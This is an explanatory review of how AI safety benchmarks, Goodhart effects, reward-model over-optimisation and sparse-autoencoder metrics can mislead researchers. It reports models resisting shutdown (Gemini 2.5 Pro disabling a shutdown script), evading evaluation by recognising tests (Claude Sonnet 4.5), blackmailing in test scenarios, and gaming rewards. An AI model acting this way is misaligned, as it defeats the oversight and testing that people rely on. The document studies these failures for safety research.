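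Low correlations are even harder to interpret. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero with capability, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The sample is also small. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 39% or below -39% about one time in twenty, and the figures for CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval are between those limits. A strong negative correlation means that the benchmark closely tracks capability in reverse. WMDP, for example, tests dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores for fewer correct answers. Greater capability alone therefore can't make a model look safer on it, but a very weak model gets an excellent score.

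### Newer models and newer tests

The 2024 study covered models that are now far behind the best, and few of its tests involved models acting as agents. Later studies of behaviour have mostly found weaker or negative links with capability. On the MASK honesty test, for example, honesty tended to fall as training computation rose. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. It treats the Arena rating as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues tested the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment.

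Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of other agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge results and capability depended on how the team scored the same decisions. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with general knowledge at 0.71. Specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly identifies, correlated at only 0.16. When the team had tested only nine models, the correlation for specificity was 0.85, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

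R-Judge's headline metric has another weakness. This metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

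A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it lacks skill. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task they complete. The main score does not account for whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets the same credit as one that declines. Wang and colleagues could compare 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on science questions, was the safest of them on AgentHarm. Its score of 0.89 may reflect an unwillingness to do harm or an inability to complete the tasks.

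In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour across 21 models. But developers can change this pattern by training models not to behave that way, as the perfect scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own blackmail test suggest. A correlation with capability therefore applies to the models of a particular time, and depends partly on which faults their developers had chosen to work on. For this reason, Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement as training methods change.

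Safety benchmarks that are independent of capability do not all measure the same property. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine benchmarks that have low correlations with capability. Most of them barely correlated with one another, but the three jailbreak tests correlated strongly.

### When tests of the same property disagree

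Two bias tests should rank models similarly, but a bias test and a jailbreak test need not. Psychologists use this idea to check questionnaires. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. Two depression questionnaires, for example, should rank patients similarly, and neither should rank them as a vocabulary test would.

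Researchers usually check what a new test measures by comparing it with one they already trust. AI has hardly any trusted benchmarks, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared whole groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "refusal" or "bias". They kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the best model hardly beat the median one and four on which formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

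Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning, ranked the models in broadly similar orders, but safety benchmarks that shared a label often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), correlations between benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore report real progress on one bias benchmark while the model got worse on another.

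Some safety groups also failed the other check. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in some cases negatively, with capability benchmarks than with the rest of their own group. This broadly supports Ren and colleagues' finding, with twice as many models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and the main patterns held in both sets.

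Two benchmarks may agree because they have the same format. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each pair of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal would correlate, based on whether the two had the same label and whether they had the same format (multiple choice, free text matched against a fixed answer, or free text graded by a language model). Having the same format was about twice as good a predictor as having the same label. When the team distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the label no longer helped at all. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark resembled other multiple-choice benchmarks more than it resembled refusal benchmarks with free-text answers.

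The bias benchmarks showed a similar effect. The team found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more closely than two gender tests from different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias were stable properties of a model, the two gender tests should have agreed more closely.

Desai and colleagues also examined a few benchmarks individually, including BBQ. It contains questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The accuracy score on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only evidence about bias that companies publish when they release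 a model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting accuracy on BBQ's unambiguous questions as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

Knowledge can also lower a model's score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they lose marks if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may predict larger differences and so score lower. Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than they did with scores on other bias benchmarks.

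Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measured clearly different things. Refusal benchmarks count how often a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks count how often it turns down harmless ones. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, as the designers of the over-refusal tests had expected. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so that score means little unless the developer also reports the model's over-refusal score.

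Two tests can also agree because they measure the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test, both of which measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. That estimate is very uncertain, since the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when they varied which developers' models they included. In their first seven models, they also saw an apparent trade-off between safety on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

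Desai and colleagues caution against treating every weak correlation as a fault, because what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the setting, and a safety concept may have several dimensions. They mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score is useful even though it adds up five signs that need not correlate. But if bias also has several dimensions that need not correlate, a developer can't choose one bias benchmark to stand for the rest.

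### Looking inside a single score

The same problem can arise within one benchmark, because its questions may depend on different properties. An average score can't show this, since two models that each pass 70% of the questions may have passed quite different ones, and two models with different averages may differ only on the hard questions.

Psychologists handle this with item response theory, which estimates from a table of passes and failures how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In a common version, the probability that model $i$ passes question $j$ is

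$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% on a question with $a_j = 1$ and 95% on one with $a_j = 3$. Here "ability" just means whatever makes a model pass, which on a refusal test would be a tendency to refuse. If a single $\theta$ for each model predicts the whole table well, the questions may all measure one property. If each model needs several, they probably don't.

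Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one number. Four of the five contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. Three of those four were saturated, meaning that nearly all models passed nearly all questions. Their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so they did little to distinguish between models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still varied enough to study. Saturation is common elsewhere too. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

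HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on 398 of these requests. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted different versions of the theory to the rest, and checked how well each version predicted the hidden ones. The best version with a single ability gave the hidden results a typical probability of 72% (a log-loss of 0.322). A version with a separate ability for each kind of request reached 77% (0.258) and did better in all five random splits of the data. Using seven abilities, one for each topic such as cybercrime or harassment, improved the prediction only slightly.

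Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright ability correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mainly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. A developer could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by removing copyrighted books from the training data, without changing how the model responds to a request for a weapon.

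Removing the copyright items weakens the case against a single score. Separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one ability, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues do not claim this establishes two distinct properties. An average over the remaining 298 items may be good enough for many purposes.

They also looked for items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models behaved differently despite having the same estimated overall ability. They found 13, but only one remained when they matched the models on ability at each kind of request separately. An apparent difference between companies may therefore come from averaging over different kinds of request. They can't rule out real differences, because they estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were checking. The study also relied on two language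 models to grade the answers, and it counted an answer as a failure unless both gave it a perfect grade.

Desai and colleagues fitted a simpler form of the theory to pairs of benchmarks and measured how often the fitted model could distinguish a pass from a failure when given one of each. For a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal one, this rate was 6.2 percentage points higher when the model used a separate ability for each benchmark than when it used one for both. The gain was 2.1 points for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 1.1 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one. By this measure, reasoning and knowledge are hardly separate properties in current benchmarks.

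### Building better benchmarks

Many of these faults begin in the benchmark's design. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of their examples. Over a quarter relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to get, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Only 35% came with a comparison to other benchmarks for similar properties, so most designers had not checked for the disagreements that Desai and colleagues later found. Other reviewers might have arrived at somewhat different percentages, because Bean and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article.

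They offer a checklist of eight recommendations. Designers should define the property and say what it excludes, measure its parts separately, and control for other skills that affect the score. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of the task, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have seen the questions in training. They should also report uncertainty, study models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the property.

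Bean and colleagues demonstrate the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it reasons badly, misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error. GSM8K's designers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build this help into the benchmark by letting every model answer with a formula, which the scoring program would then calculate. They would also rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem requires. The same approach could help with BBQ, where designers could first test whether a model can follow the logic of an ambiguous question that involves no stereotype.

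Some of the remedies take little effort. Ren and colleagues ask designers to publish the correlation between a new safety benchmark and capability. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. Stewart and colleagues' method works for any benchmark with published results for each item. All of these checks can show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, but they can't show that it predicts what a model will do in use.

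*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with the practice of safety engineers, who describe a risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The review found that 81% tested known risks with prompts written in advance, 68% used a single exchange between user and model, and only two were designed to find unforeseen problems.

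One of their ten recommendations is to weight failures by how often the situation arises. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful or toxic ones 0.14%. The estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore

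$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 1 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

for self-harm, and about 7 in 100,000 for hateful or toxic content. The two refusal rates look almost the same, but the second kind of failure would happen about six times as often. A developer would still have to decide how much worse one bad answer about self-harm is than one hateful answer, so Yu and colleagues also want designers to justify their scales of severity.

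They tried out their recommendations in a small benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. For suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases. Most of the difference came from the number of users, since the team assumed ChatGPT had 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. Such an estimate could help a health authority decide where to act first, but it is a poor measure of alignment because it would improve if ChatGPT's users left for another service, even if the model stayed the same.

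## What goes wrong when a proxy becomes the target?

A proxy that was a fair guide can become a bad one once people try to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

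According to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In alignment research, a popular honesty test would stop measuring honesty under Goodhart's law, and under Campbell's law it would also make the research worse, because researchers would choose projects that raise the score over projects that would teach them more.

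*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses both laws and distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Suppose a laboratory tries 100 methods for making a model more honest and adopts the one with the best test score. Each score $S$ is the method's true value $V$ plus an error $E$, which comes from things like the choice of questions. For simplicity, let $V$ and $E$ be independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nothing distinguishes $V$ from $E$ in the sum, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

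$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The scores have a variance of $1 + 1 = 2$, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning score at about 3.5. The winner's expected true value is only about 1.8. It is still a good choice, but a laboratory that took its score at face value would think it about twice as good as it is. With a noisier test, whose errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would rise to about 5.6, while the winner's expected true value would fall to about 1.1.

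This is regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect. It is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building intelligent agents, suggests using Bayes' rule, which in the first example means halving the score. A laboratory that doesn't know the size of its errors can test the winner again on new questions. The new error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the second score will be about 1.8 on average.

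Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If training pushes the chatbot towards extreme scores, it may write answers unlike any of the ordinary ones that people compared, and the reward model's predictions about those may be worthless. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, an error that can't be detected from readings in normal weather.

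In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal. People tend to prefer informative answers, which tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) explains that a reward model may therefore learn to reward length, and the chatbot will then write longer answers that are no better. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt at training, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, is a similar case. Safetywashing can also work this way.

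Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Companies and researchers can respond to a safety metric in the same way, and an AI system might too. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the drop to the model's greater ability to recognise tests, which let it pass by choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. That figure is uncertain because such an intervention can have side effects. The perfect score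 was misleading, but it is unclear whether the model had a goal that conflicted with Anthropic's or had simply learned to behave its best in tests.

### When very large errors are common

In the selection example, a higher score always meant a better method on average. This may not be true if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

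If a method scores 10, and its true value and error follow the same bell curve, the most likely explanation is a true value of 5 and an error of 5. This changes if the probability of a large error falls only with the square of its size. An error of 10 is then about four times less likely than an error of 5, while a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0. The score is therefore about 70,000 times more likely to consist entirely of error than to be split evenly between true value and error. A laboratory that compared enough methods would end up with one with an enormous score and an ordinary true value.

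El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish between a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising a proxy too much is useless for the goal, and a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

Developers usually try to limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the original. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the new one, the divergence is

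$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty allows the best trained model to reach any level of true value.

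Suppose that one in a trillion of the original model's answers earns a mistaken reward of a million. If the trained model gives such an answer once in a thousand replies, its average reward rises by about 1,000. The divergence from the original model is only about $0.001 \times \log(0.001/10^{-12}) \approx 0.02$, so even a penalty of 1,000 points per unit would subtract only 20. The other 999 replies are the same as before, so users gain nothing. If the errors followed a bell curve, an answer with one this large would be so rare that the penalty for producing it that often would exceed the reward.

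Kwa and colleagues measured some existing reward models and found that their reward distributions appeared to have light tails. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in real-world data. Heavy tails seem most likely to matter for agents whose reward comes from software, where a single bug could produce a score far outside the usual range.

### Over-optimising a reward model

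To measure how a proxy diverges from its goal, researchers need to know the true value, which for a chatbot means asking people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

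The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \times d^*$. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain disappears once the KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the best stopping point. A developer who looks only at the proxy score sees steady improvement throughout.

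Independent bell-curve noise alone could not have caused this fall, because selecting on a score with such noise still raises the true value, though by less than the score suggests. The proxy's errors on the answers that training favoured must have been more systematic. The experiment is also limited because the gold model is not a person. Gao and colleagues note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so they advise caution in applying the curve to models that could.

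Many developers have since adopted methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but these methods have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the same formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but the over-optimisation remained and may have worsened, so there were evidently other shortcuts besides length.

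The formula is still incomplete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. A developer therefore can't yet use the curve to calculate how much more training a given amount of extra data would allow.

### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a model, had no gold score. For several years many of them worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and measured progress by two numbers that turned out to be poor measures of its usefulness.

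As a language model reads a text, it represents each word at each stage of processing as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the list $x$ as a much longer list $h$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

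$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers hope each entry of $h$, called a latent, will stand for one concept that a person can understand, such as a city or a harmful request. An auditor could then see which concepts the model was representing at any moment.

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so researchers cannot train an SAE to find them. Instead, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench*, they train it to minimise

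$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes latents towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers typically judged new designs on this trade-off, favouring the one with the lowest error for a given number of active latents.

Researchers also checked how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. If the model's loss is normally 2.0, 10.0 with the activations set to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered $(10.0 - 2.4)/(10.0 - 2.0) = 95\%$ of the loss.

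Both numbers are sensible requirements, because an SAE that rebuilds the activations badly is missing something, and one that uses thousands of latents for each word is hard to read. But optimising them can produce latents that make no sense. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal" would have to activate both for the word "pig". If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pigs" instead, it only has to activate one. Researchers call this feature absorption. A latent that seems to detect words beginning with S may work for 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%, because other latents have absorbed those words. Karvonen and colleagues also describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent for each input. In theory it could rebuild every activation perfectly by memorising it, without explaining anything.

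### Better metrics for SAEs, and their own flaws

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The metrics included reconstruction, feature absorption, how well another language model could describe each latent, and how well a single latent could identify a known concept. Two others tested whether the SAE separated concepts cleanly. In spurious correlation removal, for example, the testers start with a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender, delete the latents most associated with gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions.

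Gains on the old proxies did not reliably carry over. Matryoshka SAEs, a design that learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, were somewhat worse than several rivals at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, so anyone choosing by reconstruction would have rejected them. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design, but for most of them it worsened absorption and made concepts harder to separate. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly reports that SAEs trained specifically to preserve the language model's predictions matched other SAEs on prediction loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench metrics.

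The new metrics were proxies as well, and Chanin, a co-author of the benchmark, later audited them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. He also included a perfect SAE, which had the right features and activated them correctly. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one. On real activations, some versions of this metric fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The other test of separation, targeted probe perturbation, had similar faults, and Chanin recommends using neither. Matryoshka SAEs had scored best on five metrics, including these two. The case for that design is now weaker, but it still has some support because some of the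 other metrics were more reliable.

Chanin's audit also contains a real example of regressional Goodhart. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three different random seeds each. On nine of the metric settings he examined, a different variant won with each seed. A researcher who trained the variants once and published the best would mostly have been selecting noise. The old reconstruction error varied little between seeds, less than any other measure, and clearly distinguished between SAEs, but it could not show whether their latents meant anything.

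*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions in which the features' directions or patterns of activity were fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. Ordinary SAEs may still learn something, but these scores, which researchers had used as evidence that they do, cannot establish it.

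### A practical test at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more direct test in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make some useful task easier.

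They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. The training set had 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks. The 3,850 test examples came from different sources and included jailbreaks not in the training set. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as instructions to put dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

The simplest alternative was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. The team thought a probe that uses only a few SAE latents should do better on unfamiliar examples, because it has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

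The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations was also significantly worse on unfamiliar examples. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent, although designers had spent years reducing reconstruction error. That error is averaged over all activations, so it gives no special weight to the part that matters for safety.

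The SAEs did help in one respect, by quickly revealing that harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently in ways a probe could exploit. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, and thought they could probably have found them by other means, given more time.

Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, based on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported poor results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* had found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple methods, even in difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour.

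### Disagreement over what the test showed

Marks, the Anthropic researcher who wants a metric for auditing, thought the team had tested the wrong claim. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a probe that generalises better, because that depends on whether classifiers improve when they rely on only a few concepts. If a simple method won, he would lower his opinion of interpretability as a whole more than his opinion of SAEs. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because it suggested they had failed to find the right concepts.

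Another commenter in the same discussion argued that "harmful intent" is a human category and that the model may use a slightly different one. An SAE that found the model's own concept would then score lower on a test based on the human one. On this view, researchers should have tested how well SAEs predict something about the model, such as whether it would refuse a request. This is a good objection to using the test to measure how well SAEs describe a model, but it matters less if the aim is to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe does that better and with less compute.

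Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody can collect labelled examples that isolate the problem. For example, a model might tell people what they believe to be correct instead of what it believes itself, and it may be impossible to tell from its answers which it is doing. Marks once used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier without any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words worked nearly as well. Marks says this made the original result less impressive but did not undermine the argument.

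*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) tries to reconcile the evidence by arguing that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, and the positive ones from tasks where they want to find concepts they had not thought of. This fits the experience at Google DeepMind, where SAEs failed as detectors of harm but worked for finding unexpected faults in the data. Some researchers still build on the second use, as in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which uses sparse features to compare and audit models. But SAEs are harder to evaluate when used this way, because nobody can score a search for unknown concepts without knowing what there was to find.

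### Proxy tasks in place of reconstruction error

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on the Google DeepMind team set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and thought they had made much slower progress than they could have, because they had measured it by reconstruction error and sparsity. They didn't know how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

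They now recommend that researchers choose a "North Star", a step that would clearly help to make advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task, an objective problem on today's models that measures progress towards it. Success on the proxy task should convince a researcher that the North Star is closer. Finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model meets this standard, but reducing reconstruction error does not.

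In the team's work on shutdown, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. To find out whether this was real misalignment, the team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, a clearer prompt should solve the problem. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied. This result is better evidence than a plausible story about the model's motives, because the prediction could have failed.

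The team did not need special interpretability tools for this, and they advise trying the simplest methods first. They give Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness as another example. Steering suppressed it most effectively, using a direction that researchers had found by comparing only two prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, although people had hoped that years of work on them would yield cleaner directions.

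A proxy task can also become a bad target. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that lied more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to test their methods on different data and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, still identifies Goodhart's law as the main risk of the approach.

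Other critics think the approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues, much like Campbell's law, that when a field pursues both understanding and a measurable result, the measurable result takes over. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and that demanding a practical route to impact steers people away from such work. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but expects too many researchers to do so anyway because they enjoy it. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable, which seems short for the kind of work Ngo has in mind.

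The history of SAEs supports one of the team's claims, that a proxy task lets researchers compare a tool with other methods before the field has spent years on it. Reconstruction error misled researchers mainly because it compared SAEs only with other SAEs. When researchers tried a task that other methods could also attempt, a linear probe beat the SAEs. But a proxy task can't show that a method will work on future models, and the pressure to do well on it will grow if careers come to depend on it.

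Researchers can reduce that pressure by using the task less often. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, explores a model's behaviour freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he is wary of focusing too much on such tasks during the research. A task used only at the end has less influence on researchers' choices, so success on it is better evidence that they have understood something.

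## Do better alignment scores show that models are becoming safer?

A fixed benchmark can't react to what a model does, and the best models already get nearly perfect scores on many of them. Laboratories therefore also use automated auditing, in which one AI system probes another for misbehaviour and either the prober or a third system grades the transcript. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes it in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) as the best alignment metric so far, though a "very imperfect" one. Audit scores have improved a great deal since early 2025, but Anthropic's estimate of the danger from its own models has risen over the same period.

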